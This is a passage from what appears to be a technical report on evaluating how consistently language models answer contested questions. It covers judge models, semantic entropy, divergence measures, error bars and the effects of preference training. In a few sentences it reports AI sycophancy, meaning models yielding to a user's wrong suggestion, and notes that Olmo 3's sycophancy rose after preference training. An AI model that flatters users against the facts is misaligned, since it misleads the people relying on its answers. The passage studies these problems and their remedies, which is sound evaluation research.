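Refusals and misunderstandings need their own labels. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked two small models questions, such as whether a model would accept more resources than its task needs, to test whether fine-tuning had changed them. A judge model sorted most of the replies into fixed categories. The judge did worst on replies where the model had misunderstood the question, for example by discussing the user's situation instead of the model's, because the judge still put them into one of the categories.

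Merging labels can also mislead. Kaplan counted hedged replies as not aligned, which makes sense when only one answer is acceptable. But if an evaluator merged neutral replies about euthanasia with opposing ones, a shift from support to neutrality would look like a shift to opposition.

The judge also has to see the question. "Yes, with strict safeguards" supports legalisation if the question was "Should euthanasia be legal?" and opposes it if the question was "Should euthanasia be illegal?" But the question's wording may then affect the judge's label. To check, the evaluator can have the judge label replies whose stance is clear without the question, pairing each reply with every wording. If a reply's label changes with the wording, the judge is contributing to the measured inconsistency.

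### Checking the judge

The simplest check is to run the judge again on identical text. When Kaplan did this with 600 replies, the judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much lower consistency when it ran several judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts. Even the most reliable judge gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. A third run would have lowered Kaplan's figure by only a few points, so the difference probably comes from the task, since sorting replies into a few clear categories is easier than judging their quality.

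Random errors by the judge look like within-prompt spread. If a model supports legalisation in every reply and the judge mislabels 5% of them at random, two replies to the same prompt will seem to disagree 9.5% of the time. Re-running the judge can reveal this kind of error, but not a mistake it makes every time.

Finding the judge's consistent mistakes requires human labels. The evaluator should draw replies at random from every wording and hide the judge's labels from the human readers. Each reply needs more than one reader. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), the reliability of one person's ratings was only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the average of three people's ratings was acceptable. On a contested question, the readers should include people from both sides, since a supporter of legalisation might read a balanced reply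 as hostile. Kaplan's own human check was limited, since he labelled only 20 replies himself. An AI assistant labelled those and 40 more.

Even when an LLM judge agrees closely with people, tests based on its scores may find differences that don't exist. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations in which two conditions were the same. With a yes-or-no judge whose agreement with people was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, tests could still find a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

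This happens when the judge's mistakes depend on something that differs between the conditions. In one of Arawjo's examples, with simulated data, a judge gave long texts higher scores and therefore missed the benefit of an instruction to write plainly. Its scores showed a change of −0.08 points out of 25, while the corrected estimate was +1.43. The same could happen with replies about euthanasia if one wording produces longer replies and the judge tends to label long replies as neutral. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when the same judge scores a model before and after a change, but this holds only if the biases affect both sets of replies equally.

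Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and remove it. In its simplest form,

$$\text{corrected share} = \text{judge's share, all replies} + (\text{human share} - \text{judge's share, replies with both labels})$$

Suppose the judge finds that 40% of 1,000 replies take a side. In a random 50 of them, the judge finds 44% and people find 34%. The corrected share is 40% − 10%, or 30%. The full method also gives the judge less weight if its labels track the human ones poorly. The result is about as precise as a larger number of human labels would be on their own:

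$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

Here N is the number of replies, N_lab is the number with human labels and ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. With ρ² = 0.6, the 50 human labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 116 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels per condition (here, per wording). People should label a separate set of replies for improving the judge's instructions, because a judge tuned on the test labels will look more accurate than it is.

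The correction works for averages, such as the share of replies that take a side, but it doesn't apply directly to flip rates. To check those, the evaluator could have people label every reply to a few of the questions, then compare the flip rate from their labels with the rate from the judge's labels.

The choice of judge can affect scores more than randomness within one judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges assess 141 replies to safety prompts. Differences involving the judges accounted for about 73% of the variance in the average safety score, while the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own. Kaplan found that the judge contributed only 2 to 16% of the noise, but he was measuring how often one judge disagreed with itself, not how much different judges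 disagreed with one another. An evaluator who uses a single judge can't see disagreement between judges, so it makes sense to use judges from two or three developers and report how much the results differ.

### Grouping replies by meaning

A judge with fixed labels can only find the answers that the evaluator expected. The evaluator can instead group the replies by meaning and count the groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to find questions on which a model makes up its answers.

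They sampled ten answers to each question. A language model then compared each new answer with one answer from every existing group. If each implied the other, given the question, the new answer joined that group. Otherwise it started its own. The spread over the groups is called semantic entropy:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where p_c is the probability of the answers in group *c*. If the model's probabilities aren't available, p_c can simply be the group's share of the answers, which worked about as well. The table shows ten invented answers to "What is the capital of Australia?"

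| Meaning | Answers | Share | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6, including "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Sydney | 3, including "The capital is Sydney" | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.30 |

If all ten answers were worded differently, an evaluator who compared only the text would count ten groups and get 3.32 bits. The answers would seem completely inconsistent, even though most of them agree.

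Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy separated correct answers from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it averaged 0.79, while entropy calculated from the text alone averaged 0.69. They acknowledge that the method can't detect errors that a model repeats consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

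The grouping can also be too fine. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that entropy is too high when the comparison fails to detect that one answer implies another.

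This is a serious problem for balanced answers about euthanasia. Suppose Model A writes ten essays that all set out both sides but discuss different considerations, such as pain relief or pressure from relatives. No essay implies another, so the method could count ten groups and report 3.32 bits for a model whose stance never changed. Farquhar and colleagues also found long texts difficult. For biographies, they broke each text into single factual claims and tested those one at a time, but a stance usually depends on the essay as a whole.

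Grouping the essays by stance would fix this, and Model A would score 0. But a model that supported legalisation every time would also score 0, because entropy measures disagreement between replies and misses the disagreement within a balanced essay. High entropy is a reasonable sign that a model doesn't know the answer to a factual question, but on a contested question a model can express uncertainty in every reply and still have zero entropy. The evaluator therefore has to report the model's stances alongside the score.

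An ambiguous question can also raise entropy, so *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) groups clarifications of the question instead of answers to it. If the clarifications fall into several groups, the evaluator should define the practice the question asks about before measuring the model's stance on it.

### When the scoring method creates the variation

A poor scoring method can make a stable model look sensitive to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity reported by earlier studies arose this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each, and scored the same tasks both with rigid rules and with a judge model.

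One benchmark's scoring rules compared words, so "Fifty years" got only half credit when the reference answer was "50 years". Rigid scoring of multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, without checking the text it would write. A judge instead read the written answer and decided whether it matched the reference.

The effect could be large. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the rigid method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points with that method and 0.5 points with the judge. The table shows how closely the rankings of models agreed between templates, where 1 means the same order. It also shows how often human readers judged one model's answers to a question to be all correct or all incorrect across the twelve templates.

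| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, rigid scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same result on all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The judge made little difference on MATH, where the rules already recognised equivalent expressions. Rules can therefore work well if they allow for different ways of writing the same answer.

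However, 27% of the questions in the human check across all six benchmarks still switched between right and wrong at least once. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, nearly half did, and the rankings still varied considerably with the judge. Average accuracy can stay stable despite such switches, as it did in the work of Faghih and colleagues.

Searching for fixed phrases can also exaggerate inconsistency on contested questions. A program that searched replies for "should be legal" would miss "I favour legalisation" and count "some say it should be legal" as support, so it would report changes of stance that never happened. The finding that models are fairly stable doesn't extend to these questions, because every benchmark had an answer key. The judge also had an easier task, because it only had to compare each answer with a reference. Without a reference, a judge can hide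 real inconsistency by labelling every hedged reply as neutral.

Hua and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, so their study measured no within-prompt spread.

### Flip rate and divergence

Even with perfect labels, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. A flip rate records only whether the most frequent stance changes. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far the whole distribution of stances moves:

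$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of each stance under two wordings, and H is the entropy defined above. The divergence is 0 bits if the shares are identical and 1 bit if the two wordings never produce the same stance. Moore and colleagues also used this divergence (see the next section). For more than two wordings, the divergence is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual distributions. This is the between-wording part of the earlier split, with entropy in place of variance.

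| Support under wording 1 | Support under wording 2 | Does the majority flip? | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | Yes | 0.007 |
| 95% | 60% | No | 0.14 |
| 95% | 90% | No | 0.007 |
| 95% | 5% | Yes | 0.71 |

The remaining replies all oppose legalisation. The model in the first row is more brittle than the one in the second by flip rate, but the second model's change is about 20 times larger by divergence. Both descriptions are accurate. The first model was almost evenly divided throughout, and a small shift took it across 50%. The second model's majority answer stayed the same, but the share of users who got the opposing answer rose from one in 20 to eight in 20.

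An evaluator should report both divergence and the flip rate, along with the shares themselves, because neither measure is enough on its own. Divergence is the same for the first and third rows, although the majority changes only in the first. The flip rate is the same for the first and fourth rows, although the fourth is close to a complete reversal.

Small samples inflate divergence too. If a model supports legalisation half the time however the question is worded, the measured divergence between two batches of ten replies will average about 0.04 bits, more than five times the true divergence in the first row. Divergence therefore needs a baseline from identical prompts, as the flip rate does.

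### Error bars

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 contested questions in eight wordings each, collects ten replies to each wording, and finds that 30% of the 8,000 replies take a side. Treating these as 8,000 independent observations gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and a 95% interval from 29% to 31%. That interval is far too narrow, because the 80 replies to one question tend to be alike.

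Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have asked. Repeated replies then make the score for each question more precise, but they don't add questions. With Q questions, K wordings and M replies per wording, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{V_Q}{Q}+\frac{V_W}{QK}+\frac{V_R}{QKM}}$$

where the three variances are between questions, between wordings of a question and between replies to a wording. If they are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.14, the calculation is

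$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{100}+\frac{0.02}{800}+\frac{0.14}{8000}}=0.023$$

The 95% interval is 30% ± 1.96 × 2.3 points, or about 25% to 35%. Collecting 20 replies per wording instead of 10 would hardly change the standard error, while doubling the number of questions would reduce it to 1.6 points.

The evaluator can calculate the standard error without estimating the three variances, by averaging the 80 replies to each question, taking the standard deviation of the 100 averages and dividing by √100. The same method works for a flip rate. Eight wordings make 28 pairs, so each question's score is the share of its 28 pairs that flip. If the scores average 18% with a standard deviation of 22 points, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval runs from about 14% to 22%.

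For more complicated measures, the evaluator can find the interval by bootstrap resampling. A program draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all 80 replies to each question together. It then recalculates the measure, and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the results. Kaplan used this method with 10,000 draws.

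Researchers disagree about using resampling on small sets. Arawjo advises against it below 100 items because the intervals in his simulations were usually too narrow, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) raises the same concern about resampling a small number of groups. Kaplan resampled only 30 questions for his self-interest test, but when he compared two samples from the same model, his intervals wrongly excluded zero in just 2 of 40 cases, about what a sound method would produce. With 100 questions, resampling is probably acceptable. For the 40 contested questions on medicine in the example set, a method designed for small samples would be safer, and Arawjo's free software, evalstats, can choose one.

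These intervals assume that the evaluator wrote the eight wordings separately for each question. If every question uses the same eight templates, adding questions won't average out the effect of those templates. Adding questions also won't average out the effect of using a single judge. In Messing's analysis of comparisons between chatbots, nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one set of instructions contained the average over all judges and instructions only 78% of the time at a sample size of 2,000, because more data had narrowed the intervals without bringing them closer to that average.

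Two models should answer the same questions, in the same wordings, because a question that makes one model flip may well make the other flip too. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference takes account of this:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on each question. Suppose Model K flips on 18% of pairs and Model L on 13%, with standard errors of 2.2 and 2.0 points. If r = 0.5, the difference of 5 points has an interval from 0.9 to 9.1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the models had answered different questions, the interval would have run from −0.8 to 10.8. With ten models there are 45 such comparisons, and about two would appear significant by chance even if all the models were equally brittle. *evalci* (2026), another free package, adjusts for the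 number of comparisons.

Finally, the evaluator should report a model's score under the worst wording as well as its average across wordings. Suppose a developer wants balanced replies, and a model gives them 90% of the time on average but only 55% of the time under one wording. Users who choose that wording will get an unbalanced reply almost half the time. The worst wording for one question is rarely the worst for another, so the evaluator should find the lowest score for each question separately and then average those scores.

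However, the lowest of eight noisy figures will be too low. If a model gives balanced replies 90% of the time under every wording, the worst of eight wordings with ten replies each will score only about 75% on average. To avoid this, the evaluator can use five of the ten replies to each wording to identify the worst one, then use the other five replies to that wording to estimate its rate of balanced replies.

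## Testing whether preference training is the cause

If sparse preference data makes a model's answers inconsistent, training on more preference data should make them more consistent. The easiest way to check is to compare an assistant with its base model, which has seen no preference data. Two research groups made that comparison, and their results seem to conflict.

### Base models and assistants

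Moore and colleagues found that base models were more consistent. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions, including rewordings and translations, on more than 300 topics, and put them to several large open models and GPT-4o. They also gave the questions on controversial American topics to 165 people, 84 of whom answered several related questions about one topic. The table shows how much the answers within a topic disagreed, on the scale with a maximum of about 0.46.

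| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, chat version | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

The chat version was about 60% more inconsistent than the base model on average, and its inconsistency varied much more from topic to topic. When the researchers reworded a single question, the other chat models were also less consistent than their base models. For Llama 3, the paper's text contradicts one of its captions about which version was more consistent.

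This result doesn't fit the thin-data hypothesis well, but another one does. Chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. Llama 3's chat version was more than twice as consistent on the uncontroversial topics, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent.

Some of the unevenness may come from the questions. A yes supports euthanasia on three of the five euthanasia questions and counts against it on the other two. One of those two asks whether legal euthanasia could be misused, and someone can reasonably think that it could be and still think it should be legal. On women's rights, a yes always supports the topic, so a model that said yes to everything would look perfectly consistent there and very inconsistent on euthanasia. Moore and colleagues found a tendency to say yes, but overall consistency hardly changed when they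 kept only the questions on which yes meant support.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) found modest gains in consistency after alignment, their term for the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They compared the base and aligned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. Models gave short answers by choosing one of two actions. Each action came with a list of values, such as honesty or privacy, and the researchers inferred from the choices how strongly each model preferred each of 301 values.

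For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the ones it agreed with most. GPT-4o identified the values behind each argument, and a value's average position gave its rank. If privacy first appeared in the second of ten arguments in one reply and the sixth of ten in another, its average position was 0.4.

The rankings from short and long answers correlated only weakly, though the correlation was generally stronger after alignment. Nair and Wang also sampled ten long answers to each question at a temperature of 0.9, and the rankings from different samples agreed more after alignment. When they compared answers with different numbers of arguments, alignment improved agreement on the dilemmas, but not reliably on 63 survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation. The survey questions matter most for the hypothesis because they are closer to what this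 report means by contested questions.

### Could flat probabilities explain the clash?

The two methods score a model without preferences in opposite ways. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options. By that measure, a model that gives 50% to each option on every question is perfectly consistent. In Nair and Wang's test, the same model would order its arguments at random, and the correlation between its rankings would be near zero.

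| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Support on five related questions | 50% on each | 100% on four, 0% on one |
| Divergence among the five questions | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Correlation between rankings from two samples | About 0 | 1 |

Model M shows no preference between answers, while Model N strongly favors certain answers and gives the same ones every time, even though one conflicts with the rest. Both papers could be right if base models resemble Model M and assistants resemble Model N.

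Training could also raise the divergence without changing which answer a model favours under each wording. For example, if a base model supports legal euthanasia with a probability of 60% under one wording and 40% under another, training that sharpens these probabilities by raising the odds to a power greater than one would widen the gap between them.

| Odds raised to the power | Support, wording 1 | Support, wording 2 | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings | Divergence in bits |
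|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 84% | 16% | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

Every row has the same flip rate because the more likely stance always changes between the wordings, but the divergence is about 30 times larger in the last row than in the first.

This explanation is a conjecture that neither paper tests. Moore and colleagues used probabilities to distinguish a model that is equally unsure every time from one that gives firm but opposite answers. Their base model's inconsistency scores were low and similar across topics. Flat probabilities would produce that pattern, but so would mild, stable views. Moore and colleagues also suspect that their measure overstates human inconsistency, because people could answer only yes or no, while a model's answer could shift slightly. When they counted only the most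 likely answer, the difference between people and models shrank. The difference between base models and assistants might also shrink under that measure.

The questions and code are public, so an evaluator could test whether preference training is the cause. They could first compare flip rates for the base and chat versions, then sharpen the base model's probabilities until they are as lopsided on average as the chat model's and recalculate the divergence. If the base model's advantage disappears, its flat probabilities were responsible. If the advantage remains in both comparisons, training did make the answers less consistent.

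The tasks also differ in difficulty. Moore and colleagues showed a base model an example and asked it only to continue a prompt with the letter of an answer. Nair and Wang asked for a fixed number of arguments in order of preference, an instruction that a base model may follow badly. Some of the improvement after alignment could therefore come from better instruction-following rather than more settled values. To measure this, the evaluator could ask for ten arguments in an order that can be checked, such as shortest to longest, and compare the model's accuracy before and after alignment.

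### The case of the two weak models

Two of Nair and Wang's five models, mistral-7b and olmo-7b, were much less consistent than the rest even after alignment. The researchers suggest that mistral-7b may have done badly because its developers used only instruction fine-tuning. The other four models also had preference training, either direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning with a reward model.

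The five models give little support for that as a general rule, which would be useful evidence for the thin-data hypothesis. Olmo-7b had direct preference optimisation and was also inconsistent. Nair and Wang explain its result separately, as a possible effect of incomplete training or poorer data. Either explanation could be true, but the rule then leaves one of only five cases to be explained some other way. If two of five models are inconsistent for reasons unrelated to preference training, the only model without it will be one of them 40% of the time by chance.

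The models also came from different developers and differed in their pretraining, fine-tuning data and probably much else. A fairer test would start from the fine-tuned mistral-7b, train several copies on preference data, and give other copies the same amount of extra fine-tuning instead. If only the copies trained on preference data became more consistent, Nair and Wang's suggestion would look much stronger.

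### Which stage sets the stance

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show whether fine-tuning or preference optimisation caused a difference, because the assistant has usually been through both. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) separated their effects by testing checkpoints throughout each stage. They took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. At each checkpoint, the model answered all 550 questions five times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 92 of the 100 replies they checked.

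They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and responses. The choice of dataset had a large effect. On immigration, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral reply from the smallest Llama model by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral reply by only 1 point and of a supportive one by 15.

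These changes matched the data. Among the examples most relevant to their topics, the researchers classified 72% of those in WildChat as neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca as supportive. Neither dataset was compiled to teach a view on immigration.

They then trained the fine-tuned models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tried three methods: reinforcement learning with a reward model (PPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO), and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. The table shows the change in percentage points after training on UltraFeedback.

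| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, neutral | DPO, support | DPO, neutral | SimPO, support | SimPO, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | −5 | +7 | −13 | +11 | −10 |
| Immigration | +11 | −10 | +2 | −12 | +18 | −17 |
| Climate change | +20 | −18 | +1 | −10 | +27 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which seems to understate them. Most are much smaller than the 38-point change from fine-tuning, but a rise of 27 points isn't negligible. Neutrality also fell in all nine cases, so this preference data may have made the model somewhat more likely to take sides.

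Still, there is a good explanation for why the changes weren't larger. The chosen and rejected responses in both datasets tended to express similar values, and most pairs differed in length, tone or style. In the earlier formula, this means the reward gap between stances was close to zero, so training barely changed their odds.

To test this explanation, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the data always marked the supportive response as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing one. With support preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. With opposition preferred, DPO moved the model toward opposition, but opposition didn't become its main stance. PPO changed support by no more than 2 points in either direction, probably because its penalty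 for moving away from the reference model limited the change. Weakening that penalty produced larger changes.

In DPO, by contrast, a weaker penalty (a smaller β) kept the model closer to its starting point. The formula for a fully trained model predicts the reverse, so this may reflect how far training had progressed when it stopped. Two developers who train on identical comparisons could therefore end up with quite different assistants.

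These results suggest that more preference data doesn't necessarily have more effect on a model's stances. A developer could collect 100,000 comparisons about immigration and teach the model almost nothing about what stance to take, if both responses in each pair take the same one. A model could also have a settled way of answering before it sees any comparisons, because its fine-tuning examples nearly all handle contested questions alike. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that fine-tuning plays a similar role in safety behaviour. But fine-tuning doesn't settle every kind of behaviour, since Olmo 3's sycophancy more than doubled after the preference stage.

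However, *Value Drifts* measures a model's average stance, and brittleness is variation around that average. Models D and E from the earlier section on rewording both support legal euthanasia in half of their replies, but rewording has no effect on one model's stance and reverses the other's. Training could turn Model E into Model D without changing the average. It could also raise support from 20% to 70% under every wording, a large drift with no difference between wordings before or after. The researchers asked each question in a single wording, but their data and code are public, so another group could repeat the training and add two or three rewordings of each question at every checkpoint.

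### Narrower sampling and sensitivity to wording

Alignment does make a model's replies less varied. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next words a model has at each step:

$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

Here H is the entropy of the whole reply, using natural logarithms, and N is the reply's length in tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Alignment generally reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a reply could reduce it from 12 to 1.2.

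Fine-tuning accounted for much of the reduction in variety. In one family of models with public checkpoints, the branching factor on a story-writing task was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after fine-tuning and 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. Over ten tokens, that is about 1.2 million, 5,100 and 2,300 equally likely continuations. A version of DPO that kept collecting new comparisons on the model's latest outputs preserved some of the variety.

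The relative effect of the stages varies between models, though. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42% and DPO by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning reduced it by 15% and DPO by 26%.

An aligned model is not necessarily less brittle, because narrower sampling reduces the spread within a prompt but can shift the variance to differences between wordings. In the last row of the table of sharpened odds, replies to the same wording almost always agree, while replies to different wordings almost always conflict. A story task also can't show whether narrowing affects stance, because a hundred different stories about a lighthouse don't imply any disagreement.

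One experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests how narrowing might make wording matter more. They had a large base model write replies, and whenever its prediction of the next word was uncertain, a small assistant model supplied the word. Most of these words came near the beginning of the reply, and the branching factor then fell quickly. They infer that alignment works largely by steering a model towards certain openings, such as "Sure", after which the base model already has a narrow range of continuations.

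If that also applies to contested questions, the first few words of a reply may largely determine its stance. A reply to the euthanasia question that opens with "Yes" will probably argue for legalisation, and one that opens with "This is a complex issue" will probably set out both sides. A rewording could then change the whole answer just by changing its opening. This is speculation, because Yang and colleagues didn't reword contested questions, but an evaluator could easily test it by supplying the same opening words under every wording and checking whether the answers still differ between wordings.

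### Models trained on checkable tasks

Preference data may also matter less, or differently, in models that learn mainly from tasks with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues tested Llama models trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained largely on such tasks. On science and mathematics questions, these models had a lower branching factor than ordinary assistants of the same size, even after the researchers cut replies to equal lengths. Their scores also varied less between samples. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the standard deviation with one sample per question was 14 points for the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, 16 for the ordinary assistant and 28 for the base model.

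However, these models learned by imitation, and every question had a correct answer. A model can become very consistent on mathematics without learning to answer questions about euthanasia consistently. Training on mathematics might leave its answers to those questions unchanged, or change them as a side effect of adapting to a different kind of prompt.

The second possibility is worth checking because the blogger nostalgebraist remarked in April 2026 that newer assistants seem less coherent. This impression came from ordinary use, not a controlled comparison, and newer assistants differ from older ones in many ways besides the amount of preference data or reinforcement learning used to train them. But if a controlled test confirmed it, more training overall would not be enough to make a model's character more settled.

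### Training for stability directly

Researchers have also made models more consistent without collecting more human preferences. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) take a question such as "What is 2 + 2?" and add a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer. They fine-tune the model to respond to this version as it did to the question alone, so its own responses serve as training examples.

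They tried this on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on multiple-choice questions from three datasets and testing on a fourth. The training made every model more resistant to the user's wrong suggestion without lowering accuracy on the plain questions, and accuracy rose slightly in the two largest Gemma models. Training on older responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo generally worked less well.

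A second method trains the model's internal activity to be the same with and without the remark. To check whether this would help, the researchers first took the activity of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, on the plain question and copied it into the model's processing of the question with the remark. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training the model to produce that activity without the copying reduced sycophancy about as well as training on responses did.

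Irpan and colleagues also turned the same material into preference pairs, with the response to the plain question preferred over the response to the question with the remark. DPO on these pairs was extremely effective for the smallest model but was the worst of the methods for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a preference method can also teach consistency, with varying success, and the pairs don't have to record anyone's opinion. "Preference training" shouldn't be treated as one thing, since what the pairs contrast may matter more than the method or the number of pairs.

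In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to answer consistently when a question is reworded. Each training example included instructions to restate a question, write a paraphrase and check that the model would choose the same answer to both. To measure the effect, Choi tested models on three wordings of each question, with the answer options in eight orders, and calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the wordings. The published scores are logarithms of the average standard deviation. The table converts them back to percentage points, and lower figures mean more consistent answers.

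| Model | General knowledge, before | After | Mathematics, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 16.2 | 26.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.9 | 13.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Five of the six results improved, but the large gains for Llama are probably inflated. Choi selected questions that Llama 3.1 8B got fully right in some wordings and not in others. Almost any further training would disturb that pattern and make Llama look more consistent on those questions. The gains were smaller for Mistral and Qwen, which were not used to select the questions. Llama's accuracy on mathematics also fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Fine-tuning control models on the same questions without the paraphrasing step would show how much of the improvement came from that step.

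These results show that a developer can reduce some kinds of inconsistency without more human comparisons. Thin preference data could still have been the original cause, because a fix can work without addressing the cause. Both studies also used questions with correct answers, so a plain question, or the majority answer across wordings, usually led the model toward the correct answer.

On a contested question, the evaluator would have to choose one wording whose response the model is trained to give to all the others. Model C would always support legalisation if the chosen wording were "Should euthanasia be legal?" and always oppose it if the wording were "Should the law permit euthanasia?" Model B gives the same mixture of answers to every wording, with six in ten supporting legalisation and four in ten opposing it. Training it on a large random sample of its own replies would leave that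 mixture roughly unchanged, because the sample would contain about the same proportions. The method can therefore remove between-wording shift without reducing within-prompt spread.

### An experiment on quantity and coverage

To find out whether the amount of preference data matters, researchers need to vary it while keeping everything else the same. Christian and colleagues did something close to this with reward models, but their study looked at scores for single words and didn't test assistants on contested questions. *Value Drifts* followed assistants through both stages of training, but varied the content of the preference comparisons more than their number.

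The experiment would start with one base model and one fine-tuning set. If that set resembled WildChat, the fine-tuned model might already be neutral on nearly everything, and preference data would have no stance left to settle. The researchers should therefore remove examples about contested topics, then check that the fine-tuned model's stance still varies with wording. They would repeat the fine-tuning with five random seeds to get five starting models.

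Each starting model then goes through preference optimisation with different amounts of data. The table shows the number of comparisons on contested topics for each combination of total comparisons and coverage.

| Total pairs | No coverage | 1% coverage | 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

There are 50 models, including the starting models, which were not trained on any comparisons. Several training sets have the same number of contested comparisons but different totals. For example, one set has 1,000 contested comparisons out of 10,000, and another has 1,000 out of 100,000. If the two sets produce equally steady answers about euthanasia, steadiness probably depends on the contested comparisons and not on the rest.

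The researchers should draw a separate sample of pairs for each seed. If all five runs used the same 100 comparisons, they would share any accidental majority in the sample, and the researchers would miss the differences between runs that small samples should produce. The runs should also have the same number of training updates, with the smaller sets repeated, because otherwise a model with 100,000 pairs would get more training as well as more data. Repetition can lead a model to memorise its pairs, so the researchers should also compare checkpoints saved early in training.

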